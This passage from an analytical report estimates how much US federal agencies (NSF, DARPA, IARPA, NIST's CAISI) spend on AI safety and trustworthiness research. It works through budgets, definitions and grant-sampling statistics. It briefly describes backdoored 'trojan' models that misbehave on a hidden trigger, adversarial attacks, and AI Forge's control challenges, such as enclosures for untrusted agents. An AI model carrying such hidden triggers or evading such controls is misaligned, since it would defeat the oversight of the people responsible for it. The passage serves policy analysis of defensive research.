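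The Oklahoma institute's status as a dedicated program is debatable, since its main purpose could equally be to improve forecasts. Including it at $4 million a year, the same rate as TRAILS, would raise the 2024 total by nearly half, to $12.4 million.

The law behind the institutes also requires them to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI, so all 25 may be doing some relevant work. The Council estimates that agencies invested $69 million in the whole network in 2024, but it does not say how much went to this work. For most institutes, including TRAILS, it refers readers to NSF's award database instead of giving an amount.

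The tally could easily leave out more research than it includes. The Federation's estimate of 10 to 15 percent, based on a sample of individual grants, suggests that most of the research is in general programs.

### Other research in dedicated programs

The tally also overcounts, because it treats everything in a dedicated program as safety or trustworthiness research. Some of the fairness grants used AI to make society fairer, rather than making AI itself fair. One 2021 project listed by NSF set out to build language software to make legal documents understandable to the public. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* describes first-round projects that used AI to study racial disparities in health care and the distribution of food to people in need. These projects may be valuable, but they are closer to application research.

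TRAILS is similarly mixed. Its 2026 seed grants include technical safety research on autonomous drones and a project to help local governments with AI policy. An estimate of how much NSF spends on making systems safer would exclude the policy project.

The safe-learning program has less of this problem because it has strict rules on what qualifies. All 11 of its first projects aim to prevent harm from failures or unintended behavior, so on a literal reading they meet even the narrow definition. But few concern the advanced, general-purpose systems that definition focuses on. Open Philanthropy classified its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, yet most of the first-round money went to research on robots, vehicles and other control systems.

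The choice of definition changes the result for 2024 by a factor of more than fifteen:

| What counts | 2024, millions of dollars | Share of NSF's $635.65 million for AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three programs | 8.4 | 1.3% |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems only | 2.8 | 0.4% |
| Its two generative AI projects only | about 0.5 | under 0.1% |

The last row assumes that the two projects received average-sized grants and that the donors paid the same fraction of those grants as of the rest of the round. It leaves out any work on general-purpose models at TRAILS or in the fairness program.

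### What NSF now plans to spend on AI

NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and the same amount for 2027. The 2026 request was 3.1 percent above the 2024 plan, while most other areas faced deep cuts. NSF's *Summary Tables* show biotechnology falling by 30 percent and advanced manufacturing by 65 percent.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the same $655.23 million would be a 32 percent cut to NSF's AI funding in 2027. That implies a baseline of about $960 million, probably for 2025, since Zhang compares NSF's directorates against that year. Either NSF's AI funding grew by half in a year or NSF changed what it counts as AI. NITRD's AI total for NSF made a similar jump between editions. The tally's $9.3 million for 2025 is 1.0 percent of the larger baseline.

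Neither request is a good guide to what NSF will spend. Congress rejected the NSF cuts proposed for 2026, and the 2027 request again proposes to cut the agency by more than half.

The 2026 request gives no dollar figure for safety or interpretability, and its AI table is divided only by directorate. The text lists the "explainability and robustness" of AI decisions and software engineering for reliable AI programs among many research topics, but gives no amounts for them. NSF promises to keep supporting the AI institutes but does not mention Safe Learning-Enabled Systems or Fairness in AI.

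The directorate figures show a shift that could matter for safety research. AI funding in the computing directorate, which ran the safe-learning program and co-ran the fairness program, would have fallen from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million. AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences programs. Much of the AI research in those fields is probably about applications.

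NSF's *Summary tables* page for 2027 lists a table of AI funding but none with safety or interpretability in its title, so any separate amount for either would have to be in the AI chapter. The overview in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) does not mention AI safety, but it proposes test beds for evaluating AI technologies, mainly to help researchers bring them to market. It also proposes closing the social sciences directorate, which co-ran the fairness program, and moving only the continuing grants that match the administration's priorities.

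The Federation recommended that NSF start more programs on specific problems in trustworthy AI and expand them into a significant part of its AI budget. Instead, NSF archived both of its grant programs. Its next round of institutes, a $100 million investment with Capital One and Intel, included none devoted to trustworthy AI, although a new institute led by Brown University aims to make AI assistants safer and more effective. NSF's newer effort in technical safety is AI Forge, which it co-funds with DARPA.

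## Dedicated programs at defense, intelligence and standards agencies

Outside NSF, the clearest addition to the tally is CAISI, the NIST center that tests advanced AI models. It received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Congress also set a $55 million minimum for all of NIST's AI research, which some accounts mistakenly attribute to CAISI alone. CAISI and the three NSF programs together account for about 0.5 percent of federal AI research funding. DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the military and the intelligence agencies, have also run programs on making AI robust and understandable. The costs of those programs are harder to establish and could exceed the rest of the tally.

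### DARPA's assurance programs

DARPA usually funds a subject for about four years and then moves on, so its work on trustworthy AI is spread over a series of programs.

The Explainable AI program began in 2017, when neural networks were becoming much more accurate but users often couldn't tell why a system had chosen a particular answer. Research teams built systems that explained their outputs, then tested whether the explanations helped people judge when to rely on the systems. Some teams worked on tools for analysts who search images and video, and others worked on autonomous vehicles. This is interpretability research, so it counts under the middle definition.

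Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles and other machines with learned components. Engineers normally certify an aircraft's software by showing in advance that it meets a specification, which is difficult if the software learned its behavior from data. The program combined formal proofs at the design stage with monitoring during operation. Its teams also worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking evidence to the claim that a system is safe.

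Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) studied deliberate attacks, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. Many earlier defenses worked against only one type of attack. GARD looked for defenses against broad classes of attack and produced public software for comparing defenses.

DARPA has since started other programs in this area. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, partly to make the resulting systems easier to verify. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. SABER is building a red team to attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions.

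The $32.8 million drop in DARPA's AI request for fiscal 2025 doesn't show what Assured Autonomy or GARD cost, because three other programs were ending at the same time. Yearly amounts should be in the budget justification books that DARPA sends to Congress. The tally below does not include those amounts, so it is a minimum.

Counting the missing money could change the result considerably. DARPA had $322.3 million for AI in fiscal 2024. If a tenth of that went to dedicated assurance programs, those programs received about $32 million, more than CAISI and the three NSF programs did combined.

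### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for a DARPA-led program of this kind, and CAISI works closely with the two agencies on it. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that guides applicants, grew partly out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence organizations. It sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

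- AI interpretability: finding out which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, for example, or tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions.
- AI control: making systems reliably do what people intend. The challenges include models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help, secure enclosures for AI agents that may not be trustworthy, and ways to correct an agent while it is running.
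- Adversarial robustness: defending systems against poisoned training data, for example, or against attacks by other AI systems.

The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months.

Most of this research fits the middle definition. Much of the control work also fits the narrow one, because it concerns systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One interpretability challenge is harder to classify because it seeks better ways to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, but DARPA also describes it as an effort to advance those systems. A project under this challenge would be assurance research if it produced a more reliable test of AI-generated hypotheses, but capability or application research if it mainly produced a better automated chemist.

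The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition and negotiates the contracts, while a governing council picks the winners. Only US universities and military academies can apply. GovSignals, the company that operates the program's online platform, says on its website (*About AI Forge*) that each university may submit one proposal per round and that winners are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses.

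DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. The first round had a lower maximum of $1.5 million, including labor and overhead, according to GovSignals. It tells applicants to leave computing hardware and cloud costs out of their main cost estimate, so the full cost of a project could be higher than its award.

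The announcements by DARPA and NSF give no total budget or cost split between the agencies. If "several" means five awards a year, the projects would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million annually, or up to $7.5 million under the first round's ceiling. At $15 million, AI Forge would be larger than NSF's three older programs combined. Because the awards last only a year, this money would quickly drop out of the tally if the program stopped making new ones.

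In late August 2026, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Because the fiscal year ends on September 30, the program probably added little or nothing to research spending in fiscal 2026. Its first substantial contribution would come in 2027, and analysts would have to avoid counting it under both DARPA and NSF.

### Trojans in AI

IARPA's TrojAI program, run with NIST, dealt with sabotage in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. For example, a vision model might recognize stop signs correctly but read any with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this because the testers don't know what trigger to try.

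NIST prepared collections of models, some clean and some with hidden triggers. Research teams wrote software to detect which models had triggers, and NIST ran it on models the teams had not seen and published the scores. This robustness research could also count under the narrow definition when its aim is to stop a general-purpose model from concealing harmful behavior.

The program's total cost is hard to establish. IARPA's funding is part of the National Intelligence Program, and the government publishes that program's total budget but does not break it down by research program. An analyst could add up the contracts listed in public award databases, but the sum would leave out government staff costs and any unlisted contracts.

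When another agency pays NIST to run tests, the payment is normally reimbursable funding and isn't part of NIST's own appropriation. Adding up only the appropriations of NIST, NSF and DARPA would therefore miss both IARPA's contracts and the testing IARPA paid for.

### Why defense money is hard to classify

Some defense research on AI assurance takes place inside programs to build weapons and vehicles. Suppose the Air Force spends $50 million a year on an autonomous aircraft, including $6 million to show that its learned flight controller stays within safe limits, and the budget has a line only for the aircraft. A tally of dedicated programs would omit the $6 million, while a search for contracts that mention "assurance" might include the full $50 million.

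Even the $6 million may not all be research. A new way to verify learned controllers would count because other programs could use it, but standard tests of whether this one aircraft is ready to fly add little to general knowledge. The Defense Department also separates early research from the later development of particular weapons, and most weapons testing belongs to the later stages. If that testing is counted as safety research, the denominator must also include AI spending from those stages.

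The purpose of the research can also be ambiguous. Work that stops an armed drone from attacking the wrong target clearly prevents unintended harm. Keeping the drone's targeting system accurate while an enemy tries to deceive it is robustness research, but its purpose is to make a weapon more effective in combat, so it counts under the middle definition but not the narrow one.

AI Forge has a similar mix of aims, since DARPA expects the research both to make AI more reliable and secure and to help industry and federal agencies adopt it faster. These aims are compatible, because commanders have good reason to avoid systems that nobody understands. The program qualifies as dedicated because its stated subject is interpretability, control and robustness, but some of its projects may be chosen because they would speed up deployment.

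NITRD's totals also leave out classified research. AI Forge's first round is limited to fundamental research, which can normally be published. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could support classified work, and GovSignals lists IARPA and US Cyber Command among the government sponsors, without giving their contributions. Some of the program's future costs could therefore be missing from the published budget tables.

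### What Congress gave CAISI

The law that funds NIST for fiscal 2026 provides $1,249.2 million for the agency's research account and reserves $405.3 million of it for local projects requested by members of Congress (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). It sets no amount for AI or for CAISI. The AI amounts are in a separate explanatory statement, which Section 4 of the law gives the same effect on how agencies divide their money as a statement by House and Senate negotiators.

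Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes passages that provide "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also gives CAISI's appropriation as up to $10 million.

The confusion is easy to find in secondary sources. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article for a company that sells grant-writing software, Cummings (2026) first attributes the whole $55 million to CAISI and calls it the center's largest allocation ever. But the article's breakdown lists $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for other AI research at NIST. Cummings adds that the $10 million is the same as in 2024 and 2025, so the center's budget did not grow.

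NIST's later figures are slightly higher. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for AI in 2026 and describes CAISI's existing base as $11 million. NIST's inflation adjustment adds only 1.7 percent to the AI line, so it does not explain the extra $1 million at CAISI. The difference has little effect on a tally.

| NIST's AI budget, millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
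|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about 10 | up to 10 | 27 |
| Other AI work | about 41 | about 46 | 46 |
| Whole AI line | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Staff positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |

The requested increase for 2027 is entirely for CAISI. It is the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by removing local projects and ending a manufacturing program. A House committee has approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

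From 2025 to 2026, NIST's appropriations for AI grew 10 percent, while the amount it committed was expected to grow 83 percent. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, and it expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, partly from leftover funds. It can carry money over because its research appropriation does not expire.

Congress did not expand NIST's research in 2026, despite a large increase in the agency's overall appropriation. The research account grew by $392 million, but excluding local projects, it fell by about $13 million to $843.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). AI makes up 6.6 percent of that amount and CAISI at most 1.2 percent.

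### How much of CAISI's work is research

CAISI tests models, develops testing methods, works on standards and does some research, often in the same project. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for example, cover evaluations before a model's release and "targeted research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

For 2027, NIST has requested an increase of roughly $16 million for the center, with $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million to cover both research and published evaluations.

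NIST also breaks the increase down by type of expense:

| Type of expense | Millions of dollars | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay and benefits | 5.1 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 | 18% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
| Equipment, communications, services and other costs | 7.2 | 45% |

Only the contracts and grants, $3.8 million together, are clearly for outside research or development. Some of the remaining money also funds research, because CAISI's own employees do much of its research. Nine of the 34 new positions have "research" in their titles, and five more are for evaluation scientists. Others are for offensive cybersecurity specialists, data scientists, a standards architect and administrative staff. The titles don't show how much time each person would spend on new methods.

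In the request, NIST measures output by the number of published test reports on advanced models. It expects eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. The measure is sensible for a testing center, but it does not show whether CAISI has developed better tests.

Whether testing belongs in the safety share depends on its purpose. Checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon fits the narrow definition if evaluations count as research. CAISI also assesses the performance of Chinese models and the general state of AI progress, which is not safety research. The request links the $5 million for research and evaluations to AI that "protects free speech and American values", an aim outside all three definitions unless the work also addresses a characteristic such as bias. CAISI's full budget is therefore an upper limit on its spending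 on safety research.

NIST's other AI funding poses the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024, NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for an AI research center, which the commerce secretary linked to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This could count as trustworthiness research, spread over the life of the award. NIST has also put $20 million into two centers run with the nonprofit MITRE, one to raise manufacturing productivity and one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The first does mainly application research and the second mainly cybersecurity, although Cummings presents both as part of NIST's AI safety infrastructure. Counting them would add twice CAISI's annual budget to the numerator, mostly for work that isn't safety or trustworthiness research.

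### Adding CAISI and NIST to the tally

Fiscal 2025 is the best year to compare, because the published federal total for 2026 still reflects a budget request that Congress rejected. The table starts with the three NSF programs, then adds CAISI, then the rest of NIST's AI budget line.

| What counts | 2025, millions of dollars | Share of $4,191 million for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Three NSF programs | 9.3 | 0.2% |
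| NSF programs and CAISI | about 19 | 0.5% |
| NSF programs and all of NIST's AI work | about 60 | 1.4% |

The last row is too high as a measure of dedicated programs at these two agencies because it includes NIST's capability and application research and counts NIST's contribution to the TRAILS institute twice. The middle row is more useful, although it still counts all of CAISI's testing and administration as research.

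Neither row includes DARPA or IARPA. Adding the hypothetical $32 million for DARPA's assurance programs would raise the middle row from 0.5 to about 1.2 percent. An accurate DARPA figure would therefore improve the estimate much more than settling whether CAISI received $10 million or $11 million.

### Comparison with other countries' institutes

In September 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy compared the institute's funding with that of similar bodies abroad. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) put US funding at no more than $10 million for "FY24/25", less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced.

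The announced totals cover different lengths of time. Canada, for example, set aside 50 million Canadian dollars for its institute over five years, or about US$7 million a year. That was less than the American institute received if its $10 million was for one year, but more if the money had to last two. The amounts Cummings gives for 2024 and 2025 support the one-year reading.

Britain's institute began with £100 million, and the US amount looks small beside that over any plausible period. The Center for AI Policy could not find how many years the EU's initial budget covered, so it assumed five. If the budget covered three years, the EU's annual amount would be two thirds larger.

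The group acknowledged that the US compares better when the totals are divided by year, and described US funding on that basis as "middling at best." The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than its title suggests. The group also argued, regardless of the exact ranking, that the US invests far more in AI than any of the other countries, so an average-sized institute is small relative to its industry.

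The institutes also do different jobs. The EU figure is for an office that helps enforce the EU's AI law, while CAISI relies largely on voluntary agreements with companies. The comparison also leaves out safety research that each government funds elsewhere, including the US programs at NSF, DARPA and IARPA, so the size of a country's institute may not reflect the size of its research program.

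## Estimates from reading samples of grant abstracts

A tally of dedicated programs leaves out the safety research that agencies fund through ordinary grants. Finding it requires reading descriptions of individual grants and deciding what each one is for. The Federation of American Scientists did this for samples of grants from NSF's computing directorate and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI grant money went to trustworthy AI each year from fiscal 2018 to 2022. The samples were small, so the true share in any one year could plausibly have been as low as 5 percent or as high as 20 percent. Newer studies cover far more federal grants, some with the help of language models, but they don't separate safety from other AI research.

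### How the Federation sorted the grants

The Federation searched NSF's public award database for computing grants that matched any of nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", and the abbreviations AI, ML, NLP and RL. This returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year, many of them not really about AI. The search was deliberately broad to avoid missing relevant grants, since a reader could discard the irrelevant ones later.

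The Federation next gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers in each year, 500 in all. It then read each grant's title and abstract and assigned it a main research direction. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI. The rest were applications and capabilities, which included general resources such as university computing clusters. The Federation labeled grants that weren't about AI "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

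| Research direction | What it includes | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions or under attack; finding risks and ways a system could fail | about 6% |
| Interpretability | Explaining existing models; designing models that are easier to explain | about 2% |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models | about 2% |
| Privacy | Learning without exposing or using private data | under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |

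The fairness category covers only the behavior of models. Many abstracts described plans to include researchers from underrepresented groups, but the Federation did not count those plans as fairness research.

Some grants were also assigned a second or third research direction. About 18 percent of the money over the five years went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI, counting each such grant in full. If projects with trustworthy AI as their main aim received about 12 percent, counting only half of the additional money would give about 15 percent.

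The four directions together roughly match the broad definition of trustworthiness research. Robustness and interpretability, which are central to the middle definition, add up to about 8 percent. The study has no figure for the narrow definition because it groups safety with all other work on robustness. That category received only about 6 percent, so the narrow share was probably much smaller.

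Privacy's share grows from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent in the study's summary, but from under 1 percent to over 6 percent in its body. The starting figures are compatible, but the final ones are not. The body states that privacy was the largest of the four directions in 2022. That is true at over 6 percent, but at 5 percent privacy could have come second to robustness.

The growth in privacy is also hard to reconcile with the total, in which the Federation saw no trend. If the other three directions had stayed at their averages, that growth would have raised the total from about 11 percent to about 16 percent. Either the other directions fell as privacy grew, or the yearly figures varied too much for the increase to show.

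### One directorate before 2023

The estimate is now historical because the sample ends with fiscal 2022. That fiscal year ended two months before the release of ChatGPT, when two of NSF's three dedicated programs had not yet made their first awards.

It also covers only the computing directorate, which had $342 million of NSF's $635.65 million for AI in 2024. If 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI money still went to trustworthy AI that year, that would be $34 million to $51 million, at least four times the $8.4 million in the tally of dedicated programs. It would also be 5 to 8 percent of NSF's total AI money, even if the other directorates funded no such research.

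This calculation assumes that the old percentages still applied in 2024, which nobody has shown.

### How large the sampling error is

Suppose that 60 of the 100 grants sampled for one year concern AI and that 12 percent of those 60, or about seven grants, qualify as trustworthy AI. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n grants is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 60, the margin is 8.2 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 4 to 20 percent. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts, is 6 to 23 percent. Because the sample contains a tenth of the grants that the search found, the 8.2-point margin should be slightly smaller, about 7.8 points.

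The Federation's "10 to 15 percent" describes how much the yearly estimates usually varied, not their margin of error. If the true share had stayed at 12 percent throughout, the highest and lowest of five samples this size would typically have differed by about 10 points.

These calculations treat all grants as equal in size, but the Federation measured shares of money. Suppose 59 of the 60 AI grants are worth $500,000 each and the other is a $5 million research center. The center receives more than 14 percent of the money. If it works on robustness, the estimate for trustworthy AI more than doubles. Whether the sample includes the center is a matter of chance.

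If the standard deviation of award sizes equals their average, and size is unrelated to topic, a sample of 60 grants is only as informative as 30 grants of equal size. The margin of error then grows from about 8 percentage points to about 12.

The finding of no trend is weak for the same reason. If the true share had doubled from 8 to 16 percent between two years, samples of 60 equal-sized grants from each year would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Fitting a line through all five years helps a little, but the estimated change over the whole period still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the share could have risen or fallen by half without a detectable trend. The Federation's more careful wording, that there were "no dramatic shifts", is about as much as the data support.

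Even the growth in privacy research rests on very few grants. If each sample contained 60 AI grants of equal size, the number of privacy grants would have risen from perhaps one in 2018 to four in 2022. Five grants assigned at random to the two years would split at least that unevenly about three times in eight. The years in between provide some further evidence, since the Federation places the increase around 2020, but it could not identify a cause.

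The average over all five years is more reliable than any yearly figure. With 300 AI grants, the margin of error around 12 percent is about 4 points, or 5 if award sizes vary as much as in the example above. If the grants were sorted correctly, a reasonable estimate for the whole period is therefore roughly 7 to 17 percent.

The Federation chose 100 grants a year because that was a manageable number to sort by hand, and it didn't expect a sample two or three times as large to change the proportions greatly. A sample of 300 would have cut the yearly margin of error to about 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would have meant sorting about 630 of the 1,000 grants each year.

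### Sorting by judgment

A larger sample would not correct mistakes in how the abstracts were sorted. The Federation warns that its method relies heavily on individual judgment and that many of its decisions about which aim was most important were subjective.

Deciding which of a project's aims is primary changes the total only when one aim is trustworthiness and the other is capability or application, as with a medical imaging project that also studies how its model reaches a diagnosis. A method that makes a model both more interpretable and more robust counts as trustworthy AI whichever aim comes first. The estimates with and without secondary aims differ by about 6 percentage points, which is roughly the share of funding that depends on these decisions.

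A common check is for two people to sort the same grants separately and compare their answers. The raw rate of agreement can look better than it is when most grants belong to one category. If two readers each marked 12 percent of grants as trustworthy completely at random, they would still agree on 79 percent of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

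If the two readers agreed on 90 percent of grants, kappa would be about 0.53, only slightly more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The Federation doesn't report a second reader or any measure of agreement. It published the sampled grants with the direction it assigned to each, so someone else could classify them independently and compare the results.

Abstracts can omit aims that appear in the full application, which would make the estimate too low, or exaggerate aims that reviewers like, which would make it too high. The Federation suggested that NSF could ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favor projects that do. That might improve the research, but it would make exaggeration more of a problem. Nearly every applicant would have a reason to mention trustworthiness in the abstract, so a mention would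 be much weaker evidence of a project's aims.

### Abstracts written with language models

Since the Federation's sample ended, researchers have begun using language models to write grant proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied abstracts from all public NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025, and confidential proposals from two large universities. They had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were widespread, and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate the fraction of sentences in each newer abstract that a language model had written or changed.

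Use of language models in grant abstracts rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a model and another in which a model had affected around 10 to 15 percent of the sentences.

Abstracts with more signs of language model use also resembled the agency's recently funded grants more closely. Qian and colleagues ranked each year's NSF awards by how much they differed from the previous year's. Among proposals by the same researcher, those with high use of language models were about 5 percentile points lower in this ranking than those with low use. This correlation doesn't show that the models caused the difference.

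This could make sorting harder, because an abstract that closely resembles earlier successful ones may show less of what is distinctive about the project. However, when the team had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, their average distance from other grants barely changed. The rewriting changed only the style, so the later convergence seems to be partly in the research topics themselves. If so, readers could still tell from the abstracts what the projects are about.

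At NIH, the team found that high use of language models in abstracts was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than low use. It found no significant relationship at NSF. The analysis doesn't separate safety research from other subjects, so it can't show whether applicants now mention safety more often.

### Automated sorting of NIH projects

A language model can sort an agency's entire portfolio, which removes sampling error. The main example is *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026). Nananukul and Kejriwal had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the title, abstract and subject terms of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025. They told it to count a project only if it developed or applied AI in a substantive way, and to exclude ordinary statistics and computing. The model classified 9,363 projects, or 15.9 percent,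 as AI. In a second pass, it sorted those projects by purpose, field, type of data and other features.

The AI projects received an average of $675,129 each, or about $6.3 billion in total. That is more than the $4.2 billion NITRD lists for AI research at all federal agencies in the same year. Much of the difference is probably because Nananukul and Kejriwal count the whole award whenever AI has a substantive role, while NIH reports to NITRD only the part of its spending that it considers AI-related. A $3 million cancer study that uses machine learning to read scans would add $3 million to Nananukul and Kejriwal's total and perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars to NITRD's.

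Errors by the model could also contribute. If p is the true share of AI projects, s the fraction of them that the model recognizes, and f the fraction of other projects that it includes by mistake, the measured share is:

p × s + (1 − p) × f

A model that labels 95 percent of both AI and non-AI projects correctly would measure a true share of 12 percent as 15.8 percent, almost exactly the published figure. The paper says people reviewed and refined the results, but it reports no test of the model's AI labels against labels assigned by people. Human review did have a large effect on the later sorting of AI projects by disease area. The model at first put 41.5 percent of them under "other", and revised rules reduced this to 17.7 percent.

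The study has no category for safety or trustworthiness. The closest category is research on health disparities, with 536 projects, or 5.7 percent of the AI projects. But a project in this category can use AI to study why one group of patients has worse outcomes without examining whether the AI itself is fair. Such a project counts as application research under the definitions used for the safety share.

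Adding a safety category would require a more accurate classifier than counting AI projects does, because safety research is rarer. Suppose 2 percent of AI grants are safety research and the model is again right 95 percent of the time. It would label 6.8 percent of the grants as safety research, and nearly three quarters of those labels would be wrong. Much stronger models than GPT-4o-mini now exist and would probably make fewer errors, but a set of grants sorted by hand would still be needed to measure those errors and correct the total.

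### Results from other classifiers

An earlier study, *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), shows how much the choice of classifier matters. It analyzed 235,692 federal grants that began between January 2017 and May 2023, using Dimensions, a research database whose software assigns each grant to fields such as "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". Dimensions placed about 9 percent of the grants in this field. The share was 13 percent for NSF grants and 2 percent for NIH grants.

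For NIH, that is about an eighth of the 15.9 percent in the newer study. AI became more common in medicine between the two periods, but growth alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Schoeberl and Dohmen found that the number of AI grants across the government stayed fairly steady from year to year. A more likely explanation is that the database mostly labels projects by discipline, so it may put a study that uses AI to find tumors under cancer research. Schoeberl and Dohmen checked the field labels by hand and judged them reliable enough for their purpose, which was to compare agencies and types of recipient. Their study has no category for safety either.

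In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) studied an earlier stage of funding, the notices in which agencies invite applications. They searched 40,514 notices published between 2009 and 2024 for 13 AI-related terms and found 633 matches. After reading these, they kept 407 and discarded the rest, for example because "machine learning" appeared only in a standard appendix. They classified the notices by hand.

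Of the 407 notices, 124 invited research on AI or its applications. Most of the others concerned AI tools for immediate use, training in AI, or projects in which AI was only a suggested method. A few were about safety or ethics, such as a 2024 State Department notice on reducing the risk that people use AI to design dangerous chemicals. That notice would fit even the narrow definition, but Bateyko and Levy did not count safety notices separately.

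Their collection also doesn't represent federal AI research as a whole. It excludes defense and intelligence agencies and contains nothing from NSF or NIH, which probably publish their notices elsewhere. Notices show what agencies asked for, which may differ from the grants they eventually award. The study is more useful for showing what a search of other records would miss. Many notices encouraged the use of AI even though neither their official summaries nor the related spending records mentioned it.

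### The "Super Intelligence" label

Keyword searches depend on agencies and researchers using the same words from year to year. Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that AI terms have changed and that their search would miss older notices that used phrases such as "big data". Their keyword list and the Federation's share only three terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning".

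A much more abrupt change came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to agencies' websites, reports, policy documents and public statements. It defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Outside government, the term usually means a hypothetical intelligence that surpasses human abilities.

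NSF has adopted the term "super intelligence" for its entire AI portfolio. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* describes investments of over $700 million a year and traces the agency's "super intelligence research" back to the early 1960s. The amount is in line with other estimates of NSF's ordinary AI spending. A reader who took the term in its usual sense could wrongly conclude that NSF spends $700 million a year on machines smarter than people.

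The change is incomplete even on that page. It still lists the "National AI Research Institutes", and its link for finding "funding in SI" leads to a search for "artificial intelligence". NSF has also supported some of the teams in a White House competition for students. On its website, it called the first round the Presidential AI Challenge and calls the second the Presidential SI Challenge, so a search for either name would find only part of the competition's history.

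Other agencies also mix the terms. Giella reports that when the Department of Energy announced new awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects its science office listed still had "AI" in their descriptions. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so older records should keep the old term. Laws may keep it too. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, but Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress will not adopt the new name.

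A count like the Federation's can be skewed if its search misses trustworthy AI grants and other AI grants at different rates. Suppose the computing directorate makes 600 AI grants in a year and 72 of them, or 12 percent, concern trustworthy AI. If 120 of the other grants describe their subject only as "super intelligence", while all 72 trustworthy AI grants still mention "machine learning", a search without the new term finds 480 grants. The measured share rises to 15 percent although no funding has changed. If the trustworthy AI grants adopted the new term instead, the measured share would fall.

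Adding the new term to the search would recover the missing grants, but both spellings would be needed, because the term is two words in the order and usually one in the technology industry. The abbreviation SI is less useful because it also matches the chemical symbol for silicon and the International System of Units. Sorting the results of a broad search by hand could remove these false matches, but would require more reading.

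The new label also makes it harder to count research under the narrow definition. Before September 2026, a grant abstract that mentioned "superintelligence" was quite likely to be about the risks of very advanced AI, so the word was a useful search term. A newer abstract that uses it could just as well be about weather-forecasting software.

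## Research papers as an indirect measure

About 4.5 percent of the AI papers that US researchers published from 2019 to 2024 concern safety, under a definition that includes robustness, interpretability and bias. The percentage is the ratio of two counts from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers all US AI papers, including those that companies and foundations paid for. Nobody appears to have published the same count for federally funded papers, or to have converted it into dollars.

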